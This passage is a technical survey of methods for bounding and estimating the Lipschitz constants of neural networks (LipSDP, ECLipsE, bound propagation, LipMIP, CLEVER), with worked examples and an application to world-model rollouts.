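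The Lipschitz constant of a network with one input and one hidden layer is easy to compute. Each of the $n$ neurons adds at most one kink to the graph, so one can list the $n+1$ slopes and take the steepest. With more layers, this can become impractical even for a single input, because the number of linear pieces can grow exponentially with depth. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an answer within a factor of 22/21, or about 4.8%, even for one-input networks. The proof uses small ReLU circuits to turn MAX-2SAT, the problem of satisfying as many two-part logical conditions as possible, into the problem of computing a network's Lipschitz constant.

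These hardness results concern the worst case, and the proof uses networks that act as logic circuits. They imply that any fast method with a guaranteed upper bound must be loose for some networks. They do not rule out accurate estimates for most trained networks, or even a bound guaranteed to be within a factor of 2 for all of them.

### Letting every neuron choose its slope

A network with one hidden layer has Jacobian $W_1 D W_0$ wherever it is smooth. Here $D$ is a diagonal matrix of the neurons' slopes, each of which is 0 or 1 for ReLU. The biases affect which combinations of slopes occur. A simple relaxation ignores this and lets each slope take any value between 0 and 1 independently. The largest norm of $W_1 D W_0$ over all such $D$ is a global upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, because the choices include the actual slopes.

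For the two-neuron network the Jacobian is $2d_1 - d_2$, and its largest absolute value is 2, at $d_1 = 1$ and $d_2 = 0$. In $f$ itself this combination never occurs, because both neurons switch on at $x = 0$. Now shift one bias:

$$g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$$

Between 0 and 1, only the first neuron is active, and the slope of $g$ is 2. Since $f$ and $g$ have the same weights, a method that uses only the weights must return the same bound for both, and that bound must be at least 2.

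Virmaux and Scaman's method, SeqLip, uses this relaxation. In deeper networks it splits the chain of matrices into pieces that each contain one diagonal matrix. It uses singular value decompositions to share each weight matrix between neighbouring pieces, then maximises the norm of each piece and multiplies the results. Each maximum lies at a corner of the cube of possible slopes, where every slope is 0 or 1. A layer of 100 neurons has about $10^{30}$ corners, so SeqLip searches them greedily for all but narrow layers.

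Whether the output is an upper bound depends on that search, and the literature is not consistent about it. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, list SeqLip among the methods that give upper bounds, yet remark in the same passage that its greedy algorithm may come out too low. With exact maximisation the product is a proven bound. With a greedy search it isn't. Take the network

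$$3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x+2)$$

and a search that starts with all neurons off and switches on whichever one helps most. It picks the first neuron, for a slope of 3. Adding either of the others reduces the total to 1, so it stops. But between −1 and 0 the second and third neurons are on and the first is off, and the slope is −4. A SeqLip figure for a wide network is therefore best read as an estimate.

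LiPopt, from Latorre, Rolland and Cevher's *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization* (2020), keeps the free slopes but bounds the maximum instead of searching for it. By the chain rule, the gradient is a polynomial in the slopes, and each term contains one slope from each hidden layer. LiPopt bounds this polynomial from above with a sequence of linear or semidefinite programs. Allowing certificates of higher degree tightens the bound but takes more computation. If each neuron connects to only a few others, most terms vanish and the programs shrink. The method does best when distance means the largest change in any coordinate. Fazlyab and colleagues note that a Euclidean bound also covers that case, but only if it is multiplied by the square root of the number of inputs, which is 28 for a 784-pixel image. Even if LiPopt finds the polynomial's exact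 maximum, it gives 2 for $f$, because the polynomial $2d_1 - d_2$ contains no biases.

### LipSDP

Fazlyab and colleagues' method, LipSDP, replaces the list of possible slopes by quadratic inequalities. Compare two inputs that differ by $\Delta x$. Let $\Delta v_i$ be the resulting difference in neuron $i$'s input and $\Delta h_i$ the difference in its output. An activation is slope-restricted if the ratio $\Delta h_i / \Delta v_i$ always lies between two numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$. In that case

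$$(\Delta h_i - \alpha\,\Delta v_i)(\Delta h_i - \beta\,\Delta v_i) \le 0$$

For ReLU, $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, so the inequality becomes $\Delta h_i(\Delta v_i - \Delta h_i) \ge 0$. The only fact LipSDP uses about the neuron is that its output moves in the same direction as its input, and by no more than the input does.

The aim is to find the smallest $\rho$ for which $\|\Delta f\|^2 \le \rho\,\|\Delta x\|^2$ follows from these inequalities. With one hidden layer, $\Delta v = W_0\Delta x$ and $\Delta f = W_1 \Delta h$. Give each neuron a multiplier $\lambda_i \ge 0$, and require that for all $\Delta x$ and $\Delta h$

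$$\rho\,\|\Delta x\|^2 - \|W_1\Delta h\|^2 \;\ge\; 2\sum_i \lambda_i\,\Delta h_i(\Delta v_i - \Delta h_i)$$

For a real ReLU network the right-hand side is never negative, so the left-hand side isn't either, and $\sqrt\rho$ is a global bound. The requirement is stricter than necessary, because it also covers pairs of $\Delta x$ and $\Delta h$ that no network could produce. With the multipliers on the diagonal of a matrix $T$, it reads

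$$\begin{pmatrix} -\rho I & W_0^\top T \\ T W_0 & -2T + W_1^\top W_1 \end{pmatrix} \preceq 0$$

where $\preceq 0$ means that the matrix has no positive eigenvalue. Both $\rho$ and $T$ enter linearly, which makes the search for the smallest $\rho$ a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard software solves to its global minimum.

For the two-neuron network, take multipliers 1 and 2 and $\rho = 4$. The matrix is

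$$\begin{pmatrix} -4 & 2 & 2 \\ 2 & -1 & -1 \\ 2 & -1 & -3 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the left-hand side of the requirement exceeds the right-hand side by $(2\Delta x - \Delta h_1 - \Delta h_2)^2 + 2\,\Delta h_2^2$, which is never negative. So LipSDP proves a bound of $\sqrt4 = 2$. The function $g$ shows that no other multipliers can do better.

*Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) shows that the inequality always has a solution. For example, setting every multiplier to $\|W_1\|_2^2$ satisfies it with $\rho = \|W_0\|_2^2\,\|W_1\|_2^2$, which gives the norm-product bound. The optimal bound is therefore at least as tight as the norm product.

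Deeper networks need one such sum for each hidden layer. Since a layer's inequalities involve only that layer and the one before it, the matrix has non-zero blocks only on and next to its diagonal. The method also handles residual blocks, which matters because many dynamics models predict the change in the state and add it to the current state. For $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, the sum rule gives a bound of $1 + 1 = 2$. The quadratic inequality gives 1, which is exact, because it implies that the ReLU term changes in the same direction as $x$, so subtracting it can only reduce the change.

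Tight values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ matter because the bound is proportional to $\beta$ at every hidden layer. Fazlyab and colleagues treat the sigmoid as having slopes between 0 and 1, which is valid, but its slope never exceeds 1/4. With four sigmoid layers, using $\beta = 1$ instead of $1/4$ makes the bound 256 times larger. SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in newer networks, has slopes from about −0.1 to 1.1, so its $\alpha$ is negative. Fazlyab and colleagues assume that $\alpha$ is not negative, but the quadratic inequality holds without that assumption.

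### Three variants, one of them wrong

Fazlyab and colleagues propose three versions of LipSDP, which differ in the multipliers they allow. LipSDP-Neuron, the version above, has one multiplier per neuron. LipSDP-Layer has one per layer, which takes less computation but gives a looser bound. In the two-neuron example, its best bound is $(1+\sqrt{10})/2 \approx 2.08$. An older method by Combettes and Pesquet gives the same bound. It writes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ as $(x + |x|)/2$ to split the network into a linear part with constant 1 and a remainder whose norm product is 3.16, then averages these two numbers. Each additional hidden layer doubles the number of terms, so the computation grows exponentially with depth.

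The third version, LipSDP-Network, which adds a multiplier for every pair of neurons, is invalid, although Fazlyab and colleagues describe it as the most accurate. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) gives a counterexample with two tanh neurons that approximate a cosine between $-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$. The network's Lipschitz constant is about 1, yet the inequality with pair multipliers can be satisfied for any positive $\rho$, however small.

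The mistake is in a lemma about differences. When two neurons apply the same function, the one with the larger input has an output at least as large. The lemma wrongly extends this ordering to changes, claiming that the neuron whose input changes by more also has the larger change in output. For example, if one ReLU neuron's input rises from −1.5 to 0 and another's from 0 to 1, the first input rises by more, but the first output stays at 0 while the second rises by 1. The lemma isn't needed when $T$ is diagonal, and both remaining versions are sound.

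The comparison that Fazlyab and colleagues report shows that LipSDP's bounds on their digit classifiers are close to the best possible for a method that ignores biases, but not that they are close to the true constants. They conclude that the bounds nearly match the true constants because they come close to $\|W_\ell \cdots W_0\|_2$, which they call a lower bound. This norm is the network's slope where every neuron has slope 1, and the biases may rule out any such input. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$ and has constant 1, but its weight matrices multiply to 2. The norm is therefore a lower bound on what methods that ignore biases can report, but not always on the true constant.

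For the two-neuron network, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Bound |
|---|---|
| Norm product | 3.16 |
| Norm product after the best rescaling | 3 |
| LipSDP-Layer | 2.08 |
| LipSDP-Neuron | 2 |
| SeqLip or LiPopt, if solved exactly | 2 |
| True constant | 1 |

To tighten the bound from 2 to 1, a method must account for the two neurons switching on together. Biertümpfel, Hu and Seiler's *Lipschitz Bounds for Neural Networks Using a Two-Copy Linear Fractional Transformation* (October 2026) works toward this. A two-copy formulation can represent the network at both inputs, whereas LipSDP keeps only the difference between the two, in which the biases cancel. According to Kuang and colleagues, the method wraps an exponential-time algorithm around a semidefinite program to reduce some of the looseness that biases and inactive neurons cause. The exponential running time is unsurprising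 given the hardness results.

### Working through the network one layer at a time

LipSDP scales poorly to large networks. On a nine-core computer, Fazlyab and colleagues needed 82 seconds to run LipSDP-Neuron on a network with a single hidden layer of 1,500 neurons, and 735 seconds, about nine times as long, for 3,000 neurons. They bounded their largest network, with 50,000 neurons in 500 layers, in about 12 minutes, but only by splitting it into five-layer pieces and multiplying the pieces' bounds, which brings back some of the slack of the norm product.

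One can avoid that loss. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, use the block pattern of the large matrix to replace the single constraint by an equivalent set of smaller ones, and the answer stays the same. *ECLipsE* (2024) solves the small problems in sequence, from the first layer to the last. Kuang and colleagues derive it in a way that makes the idea easy to see. For each hidden layer $k$, the method constructs a matrix $M_k$ that defines a distance, $\|u\|_{M_k}^2 = u^\top M_k u$, and chooses it so that the layer never expands distances:

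$$\|\Delta x_k\|_{M_k} \le \|\Delta x_{k-1}\|_{M_{k-1}}$$

It starts from Euclidean distance, $M_0 = I$. If $A_k$ denotes the weight matrix that leads into layer $k$, the update for ReLU is

$$M_k = \Lambda_k - \tfrac14\,\Lambda_k A_k M_{k-1}^{-1} A_k^\top \Lambda_k$$

where $\Lambda_k$ is a diagonal matrix of multipliers. Chaining the inequalities shows that the last hidden layer's difference, measured with its own matrix, is no larger than $\|\Delta x\|$. A final comparison of that measure with the output weights gives the bound.

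The matrices $M_k$ account for the misalignment between layers, which the norm product leaves out. For the linear map that applies $W$ twice, carrying a distance forward in this way gives the true constant of 41.2, while the norm product gives 45.

ECLipsE fixes each layer's multipliers before moving to the next. The multipliers it finds also satisfy the constraints of LipSDP-Neuron, so its bound can't be tighter than LipSDP-Neuron's optimum, but the largest matrix it handles is only about as wide as a layer. A second version, ECLipsE-Fast, computes the multipliers from a formula, without solving an optimization problem. In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, Xu and Sivaranjani extend both versions to handle separate slope limits for each neuron and chosen inputs and outputs, with computation that grows linearly with depth. For a dynamics model, this allows a bound on how one predicted coordinate, such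 as a pole's angle, responds to changes in the state alone.

Convolutions remain awkward because a layer with 32 channels on a 64 × 64 image has 131,072 neurons when written as an ordinary weight matrix, as *ECLipsE* suggests. *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer, 2024) instead treats the convolution as a dynamical system that sweeps across the image, so the size of the constraint depends on the filter and the channels rather than on the number of pixels. It also covers pooling layers, as well as state-space layers, which pass a sequence through a linear recurrence. Like ECLipsE, it proceeds layer by layer.

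### What the extra work buys

Kuang and colleagues compared three bounds on one trained network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The network has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 ReLU neurons and 10 outputs.

| Method | Bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Norm product | 26.78 | not reported |
| Norm product after rescaling | 21.94 | 31 s |
| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 min 46 s |

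Rescaling achieves 54% of the improvement in about a tenth of the time. Kuang and colleagues report that the gap between the rescaled product and the semidefinite methods almost disappears for networks trained with adaptive optimisers. The times come from their own implementation of ECLipsE, which used a general-purpose solver at a very strict tolerance, so we can infer little from them about how fast the method can be. They did not time LipSDP, which they expect to take several times longer. They also did not compute the true constant, so the experiment doesn't show how far 17.88 is above it.

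ECLipsE's bound is a third lower than the norm product's, which is a worthwhile gain for a classifier. In a dynamics model, the same ratio would compound over a rollout, reaching a factor of about 24,000 after 25 steps. But this would help a planner only if the better bound were near 1, because a proof that errors grow at most 17.88-fold per step is too loose to use.

### World models, attention and recurrence

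World models are far larger than that classifier. TD-MPC2 (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023), a model-based agent for continuous control, comes in versions of up to 317 million parameters. The norm product is still easy to compute at this size, since one round of power iteration over all the weight matrices takes about as much computation as running the network on two inputs. Semidefinite methods are still much less scalable, according to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025). The closed-form versions of ECLipsE might handle layers this wide, but they apply to plain feedforward networks, and *ECLipsE* leaves even residual networks to future work. For a complete world model, with its encoder, normalisation layers and residual connections, the composition and sum rules are in practice the only option.

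Self-attention has no finite global Lipschitz bound. It replaces each token, a vector that represents a piece of the input, with a weighted average of all tokens, where the weights are proportional to the exponentials of the tokens' inner products. Suppose there are three tokens, the single numbers 0, $c$ and $-c$. Changing the first to a small value $\varepsilon$ changes its output from 0 to about $\varepsilon(1+2c^2)/3$. The slope is 67 for $c = 10$ and 6,667 for $c = 100$, and it grows without limit as $c$ increases.

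Most transformers normalise their tokens before attention, which keeps the attention layer's inputs within a fixed range. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) proves that the components of such a transformer are Lipschitz on the relevant bounded regions, and combines them using the usual two rules. But the normalisation itself has a large Lipschitz constant, because it divides each token by the square root of the sum of its variance and a small number, often $10^{-5}$. For a token whose coordinates are nearly equal, this multiplies small differences by up to $1/\sqrt{10^{-5}} \approx 316$. Two such layers in a row contribute a factor of 100,000 to the norm product, even if the coordinates of real tokens are never nearly equal.

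The gates in recurrent dynamics models raise a similar problem because they multiply one function of the state by another. The slope of a product $uv$ with respect to $u$ is $v$, so it is bounded only if $v$ is. In a gated recurrent unit, each new state is a weighted average of the old state and a tanh output. A state that starts between −1 and 1 therefore stays there, and a finite Lipschitz constant holds on that range. The quadratic inequalities of LipSDP describe activations with one input, so they don't cover these products without further work.

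A rollout also applies the same network at every step, and raising a one-step bound to a high power gives a bound as loose as it did for the toy model of position and velocity. Two approaches can tighten it. One is to treat the whole rollout, for a fixed plan, as a single deep network and run a layer-by-layer method through it, which takes 25 times the computation of a single step. The other is to measure the state by a different quadratic distance, $\sqrt{x^\top P x}$, which LipSDP allows. If some matrix $P$ makes the step a contraction in that distance, the model contracts over any number of steps. For the toy model, changing the velocity unit to decimetres per second was enough. Both approaches are still limited for a ReLU model because they ignore the biases, so the certificate must allow for slopes at every step that may never occur in a rollout.

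## Upper bounds that hold on a chosen region

If a ReLU neuron is always on or always off throughout a region, its slope there is known to be 1 or 0, respectively. The smaller the region, the more neurons have a fixed slope, and only the others leave the Jacobian uncertain. The biases, which LipSDP ignores, help tighten a regional bound because they determine where each neuron switches.

The network $g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ from the previous section has a global constant of 2. Its neurons switch on at 0 and at 1. On the interval from 2 to 3 both are on, so the slope is $2 - 1 = 1$ and the local constant is exactly 1. On the interval from −1 to 3 the constant is 2, because only the first neuron is on between 0 and 1 and the slope there is 2.

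### Propagating bounds through the network

To find the fixed neurons, one can pass intervals through the layers. If every input coordinate lies within $r$ of a centre $c$, the inputs to the first layer's neurons lie in

$$W_0 c + b_0 \pm |W_0|\,\mathbf{r}$$

where $|W_0|$ contains the absolute values of the weights and every entry of $\mathbf{r}$ is $r$. Applying ReLU to both ends of each interval gives the intervals for the next layer. A neuron whose interval contains zero is unstable, and its slope could be anything from 0 to 1. This range also covers the kink, where the Clarke Jacobian (another name for the generalised Jacobian of the first section) allows ReLU every slope from 0 to 1.

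The second pass runs backwards, multiplying the weight matrices and slope ranges to get a lower and an upper limit for each entry of the Jacobian. Replacing each entry by the largest absolute value it could take gives a matrix whose norm bounds the Lipschitz constant on the region. For $g$ on the interval from −1 to 3, both neurons are unstable, so the Jacobian $2d_1 - d_2$ lies between −1 and 2. The bound of 2 is exact, although the slope −1 never occurs.

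Intervals lose track of how quantities depend on each other. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, reduce this loss with linear bounds. Suppose that, in the backward pass, an entry $J$ between −1.5 and 1.5 reaches an unstable neuron, which multiplies it by a slope $d$. An interval records only that $dJ$ is between −1.5 and 1.5. But if $J$ is negative, $dJ$ can't be positive. The linear bounds use this:

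$$\tfrac12 J - 0.75 \;\le\; dJ \;\le\; \tfrac12 J + 0.75$$

The gap between the two limits is 1.5 instead of 3. The limits still depend on $J$, so some terms can cancel when the remaining weights are multiplied in. Shi and colleagues prove that no other linear bounds are tighter.

They measure distance by the largest change in any coordinate. For a three-layer classifier of MNIST digits, the norm product is 3,257, while their bound, averaged over regions around 100 test images, is 688 and takes 5 seconds to compute. For a six-layer convolutional network trained on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, the norm product is 87 million, while their bound is 25,096 and takes 137 seconds. This bound is about 3,500 times smaller, but still far too large to be useful for a rollout. They report that networks with tens of convolutional layers remain difficult, and that the bounds may be much looser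 in Euclidean distance.

For Euclidean distance, Xu and Sivaranjani add regional information to the layer-by-layer method ECLipsE. When their algorithm reaches a layer, it already has a bound $L_j$ on how fast the input to each neuron $j$ can change. On a ball of radius $r$, that input stays within $L_j r$ of its value at the centre. This narrows the range of the neuron's slope, which tightens the bounds for the next layer. On a randomly generated network of 30 layers with 128 neurons each, the norm product is about 31 billion. As the radius shrinks, their bound approaches 0.0015, the Jacobian norm at the centre. The gain is unusually large because this network is almost flat around that point. On a trained digit classifier, the average radius within which they could prove that the predicted digit stays the same was only about six times as large with the local bounds as with the norm product.

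### Exact constants

Jordan and Dimakis compute the exact constant on a region with a method called LipMIP. It uses a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable neuron has a variable $a$, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. If bound propagation has shown that the neuron's input $v$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, the inequalities

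$$l(1-a) \;\le\; v \;\le\; u\,a$$

make $a$ agree with the sign of $v$. Similar inequalities describe the backward pass, and a solver then searches for the largest gradient norm. Every on–off pattern must now come from an actual input. For $g$, having the first neuron off and the second on would require $x$ to be below 0 and above 1, so the program rules it out. The method fails only in rare cases where kinks coincide, such as the unshifted two-neuron network, for which it returns 2 instead of 1 because both values of $a$ are free at $x = 0$.

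In its basic form, LipMIP handles distances measured by the sum or the maximum of the absolute coordinate differences. On digit classifiers with three hidden layers of 20 neurons, it took 69 seconds on average. Letting $a$ take fractional values turns the problem into a linear program, which took 0.2 seconds and gave bounds 39% too high, compared with 213% for the norm product. Stopping the solver early still gives a valid bound, but it can be very loose. On the MNIST classifier of Shi and colleagues, LipMIP's average bound after two minutes was 14,219, more than four times the norm product.

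Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an answer within any constant factor for these two distances. Jordan and Dimakis's proof relies on the hardness of approximating the largest independent set in a graph, which David Zuckerman had already proved assuming only P ≠ NP.

Branch and bound is another exact approach. It keeps a list of subregions, each with an upper bound from interval or linear propagation. At each step it takes the subregion with the highest bound, splits it in two according to whether one unstable neuron is on or off, and computes new bounds for both parts. Once a part has no unstable neurons, the network is linear there and its constant is a single matrix norm. The method can discard any part whose upper bound is below a constant already found elsewhere. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) splits the input box instead. For the unshifted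 two-neuron network on the interval from −1 to 1, one split at 0 reduces the bound from 2 to the true value of 1.

*ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) extends branch and bound from ReLU networks to any piecewise linear network, including those that use MaxMin, an activation that sorts neurons in pairs. Exact computation quickly becomes impractical as networks grow, and world models have thousands of neurons or more. The computation took almost 11 hours for a ReLU network with 44 hidden neurons trained on bike-sharing data, and had not finished after 24 hours for its MaxMin counterpart.

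Exact values are still useful for checking other methods. In two of Splittgerber's tests, LipSDP-Network, the invalid version from the previous section, gave supposed upper bounds that were below the true constant. It gave 1.30 on the wine-quality data, where the true constant was 1.74, and 5,895 on the bike-sharing data, where it was 10,802. The valid LipSDP-Neuron gave 1.84 on the wine-quality data.

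Other methods can give the exact constant but don't guarantee it. In *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (2023), Ebihara, Dai and colleagues compute an upper bound by semidefinite programming and then test whether it is exact. Their semidefinite programs can't handle hundreds of ReLUs, so they first build a smaller network that behaves identically near the chosen input. *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem* (2024) uses mixed-integer programs with quadratic constraints to get lower and upper bounds, and gives conditions under which they equal the exact constant.

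### How the bound depends on the size of the region

Shi and colleagues varied the radius of the region for a three-layer network with 16 inputs, 64 neurons per hidden layer and a norm product of 33.02.

| Radius | Linear bounds | With up to a minute of splitting | Exact constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15.49 | 15.49 | 15.49 |
| 0.05 | 16.00 | 15.82 | 15.71 |
| 0.1 | 17.45 | 16.30 | not found in 1,000 s |
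| 0.2 | 40.34 | 32.70 | not found in 1,000 s |

At a radius of 0.2, the regional bound without splitting is worse than the norm product. The true constant on a region can never exceed the global constant, but a regional bound can exceed a global bound because the slack at each unstable neuron compounds from layer to layer. Both bounds are valid on the region, so one can use the lower. Jordan and Dimakis saw the same effect on networks trained on synthetic data. Over the whole unit cube, the bound from their linear program was 362% too high, while the bound from LipSDP, which does not use the region, was 39% too high.

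Even an exact regional constant may not be much smaller than the global one. On a wine-quality network with two hidden layers of 24 MaxMin neurons, Splittgerber found a global constant of 4.23. The constant fell to 3.32 when every input was restricted to within 0.1 of zero, and to 4.12 when the limit was 0.4. The smaller region mainly saved time, cutting the computation from 6 minutes to 5 seconds.

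### Regions along a plan

In a rollout, the region has to move with the state. The n-step theorem compares the predicted state with the true one, so at each step the region must contain both, as well as the line between them. Let $\delta_t$ be the bound on their distance after $t$ steps, and $K_t$ a bound on the model's constant over a convex region that contains every state the model can predict at step $t$, widened by $\delta_t$, for every action the plan might take there. Then

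$$\delta_{t+1} \le K_t\,\delta_t + \Delta$$

There is no circularity, because $\delta_t$ is known before $K_t$ is needed. As before, $\Delta$ must bound the one-step error at the true states.

The constant for the first step may not hold for later ones. Suppose the model is $s' = g(s) - a$, with actions $a$ between 1 and 1.5 and starting states between 2.2 and 3. On these states $g(s) = s + 1$, so an action of 1 leaves the state unchanged and an action of 1.5 lowers it by 0.5. The model can reach states from 1.7 to 3 after one step, from 1.2 to 3 after two, and from 0.7 to 3 after three. The starting states and those reachable after one or two steps all lie above 1, where the slope of $g$ is 1. The set reachable after three steps includes states below 1, where the slope is 2, as do all later sets. With $\Delta = 0.01$, using the first constant throughout would give an error bound of 0.25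 after 25 steps. The valid bound is about 168,000, although the states the model can predict never span more than 4.5 units.

A single fixed plan needs a much smaller region. If the rollout starts at 2.5 and every action is 1, the predicted state stays at 2.5. The region is the interval within $\delta_t$ of 2.5, where the slope is 1, so the error bound of 0.25 is valid. A planner that samples complete action sequences could therefore check each one separately. This requires one bound computation per step and per sequence, but the region doesn't have to cover every plan the agent might have considered.

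If the region must cover many plans, one needs the reachable set, which contains every state the model can predict at a given step. Computing it exactly is usually intractable, so methods enclose it in a simpler shape, often a box, and each enclosure adds states that the model can't reach. For example, a model that rotates a two-dimensional state by 45° at each step has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and the true set never grows. But the smallest upright box around a square turned by 45° is $\sqrt2$ times as wide as the square, so boxes computed one step at a time are 1,024 times too wide after 20 steps. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) and *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) both describe this problem as excess conservatism and reduce it by analysing several steps together. In the rotation example, multiplying the 20 matrices before drawing a box gives the exact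 answer. For neural networks, multi-step analysis is tighter but takes more computation, as *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) notes.

A region that is too wide also makes more neurons unstable, which raises $K_t$. The larger $K_t$ increases $\delta_{t+1}$, which makes the next region even wider. Gated recurrent units avoid this growth because their state stays in a fixed range. One region can therefore cover every step, but it is so large that the bound may be loose from the start.

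### What splitting the region costs

Splitting a region into cells tightens both the reachable sets and the Lipschitz bounds. If the whole region is convex, the largest of the cells' Jacobian bounds is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant over the whole region. But the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. Dividing each of Cart Pole's four state coordinates into ten gives 10,000 cells. Halving each coordinate of a 64-dimensional latent state gives about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$. Splitting only the cells with the worst bounds helps, but many cells may have bad bounds.

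*Closing the Loop* (2026) describes CLIPPER, a verifier that can split the set of states into cells at any step of a plan. Bounds computed from one cell hold only for trajectories that pass through it, so each cell needs its own reachable sets and bounds for the rest of the plan. The check succeeds only if every cell passes. By default, CLIPPER computes reachable sets one step at a time. It uses the more compute-intensive multi-step analysis only to tighten the sets at which a check fails.

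An agent that replans after every action must repeat this work each time. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) says the central challenge is computing tight sets fast enough to use repeatedly during planning. *BaB-ND* (2024), which plans over long horizons with a neural dynamics model, found direct bound propagation slow and ineffective because the number of neurons that need bounds grows with plan length. It instead bounds each neuron by the smallest and largest values the neuron receives across many sampled action sequences. These ranges can be too narrow, so the resulting bounds are not guaranteed to hold, but the planner uses them only to decide which parts of the action space to search next.

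## Sampled estimates and the sensitivity seen along a rollout

The bounds in the last two sections are too loose or too slow to compute for most world models. Sampling works for a model of any size because it only requires running and differentiating the network, but most of the estimates are lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant.

### From pairs of points to Jacobian norms

The simplest estimator applies the same action to each recorded state and returns the largest ratio of output distance to input distance over all pairs. A thousand states give almost 500,000 pairs, but most are uninformative. The slope between two distant points averages the slopes along the line between them, so a short steep stretch barely affects it. Each pair also tests only one direction. In a 64-dimensional latent space, a random unit vector typically has a component of about 1/8 along any given direction, so if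 the model responds to only one direction, the ratio for a typical pair is about an eighth of the model's sensitivity along that direction.

The Jacobian norm at a point is the largest slope there in any direction. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, found that the largest norm at the data points estimated the Lipschitz constant better than the largest pair slope. They checked this estimate on a small classifier with two inputs, where dense sampling is possible. The largest norm at the training points was 135.8, and a million points spread over the input square raised it only to 144.2. They attribute the close match to the network being steepest near class boundaries, where there are also training points. A dynamics model has no class boundaries. It may be steepest at contacts, such as when a robot's foot touches the ground,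 and the recorded data may contain few of those.

Khromov and Singh also measured Jacobian norms between data points on ImageNet. They took the 1,000 images with the largest norms and mixed them in random proportions. The norms at the mixtures were higher than at ordinary images, but by less than a factor of two. The same check would take little compute for a latent dynamics model. The average norm over the data is easier to estimate than the largest, but it can be far smaller, so it is a poor estimate of the Lipschitz constant.

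An optimiser can also search for the inputs where a function is steepest, instead of relying on samples to include them. Luo and colleagues maximised the gradient norm over inputs with a standard optimiser and confirmed that the softmax function has constant 1/2, where earlier work had given 1. This search needs second derivatives, which is a problem for ReLU networks. Their Jacobian is constant on each linear piece, so its norm has zero gradient almost everywhere and the optimiser doesn't move. Maximising the slope between two points on different pieces avoids this. Both methods still give only a lower bound, because the optimiser can stop at a local maximum.

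### What random points miss

Suppose a model with one input between 0 and 1 has slope 1 everywhere except on a strip of width 0.001, where its slope is 100. A uniform random point misses the strip with probability 0.999, so the chance that 1,000 points all miss it is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

In more than a third of attempts, the largest sampled Jacobian norm is 1, although the Lipschitz constant is 100. Slopes between pairs of sampled points would give a better estimate here, because the closest points on either side of the strip are typically about 0.003 apart and the output rises by about 0.1 between them, a slope of more than 30. This advantage disappears in high-dimensional spaces, where random points are rarely so close together.

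If the norms at $N$ random points are all below some level, one can be 95% confident that no more than about $3/N$ of the inputs exceed it. For 1,000 points, that is 0.3%. In a ten-dimensional state space, this does not rule out larger norms throughout a box half as wide as the space in every direction, because such a box covers only $1/1024$ of the volume, about 0.1%.

A smooth peak can be as hard to find by random sampling as a strip. For example, a gradient norm might equal 1 at the centre of a 20-dimensional unit ball and fall as $1 - r^2$ with the distance $r$ from the centre. The points within half the ball's radius make up about a millionth of its volume. The largest of 1,000 random samples is typically 0.52, and the largest of a million is typically 0.76. Gradient ascent would reach this peak easily from anywhere in the ball, but it would find the strip only if it started inside the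 strip.

### CLEVER and the extreme-value fit

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, try to estimate how far the true maximum lies beyond the sampled one. Their method, CLEVER, estimates how far an image can be perturbed before a classifier changes its label, which requires the local Lipschitz constant of the gap between two class scores on a ball around the image.

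CLEVER draws 1,024 random points from the ball, computes the gradient norm at each, and keeps the largest. It does this 500 times. Extreme value theory says that the maxima of large batches, suitably rescaled, can follow only three families of distributions, if they settle on a distribution at all. One of these, the reverse Weibull family, has a finite upper end $a$:

$$G(y) = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{a-y}{b}\right)^{c}\right) \quad \text{for } y < a$$

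Here $G(y)$ is the probability that a batch maximum is at most $y$. CLEVER fits $a$, $b$ and $c$ to the 500 observed maxima by maximum likelihood and takes $a$ as its estimate of the Lipschitz constant. For the 20-dimensional peak, the correct values would be $a = 1$ and $c = 10$, so the fit could in principle recover the maximum from batches that reach only about 0.52. In practice, when $c$ is this large, curves with quite different values of $a$ look almost the same, so the estimate of $a$ is imprecise.

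The estimate can be too high or too low, and it comes with no proof. Weng and colleagues support it with a goodness-of-fit test. For nearly all their images, the test did not reject the reverse Weibull distribution. This is weak evidence, because the test compares the fitted distribution with the sampled maxima, while the end point lies beyond them. If a steep strip covers a millionth of the ball, all 512,000 samples miss it with probability 0.60, and the fit then looks as good as it would without the strip.

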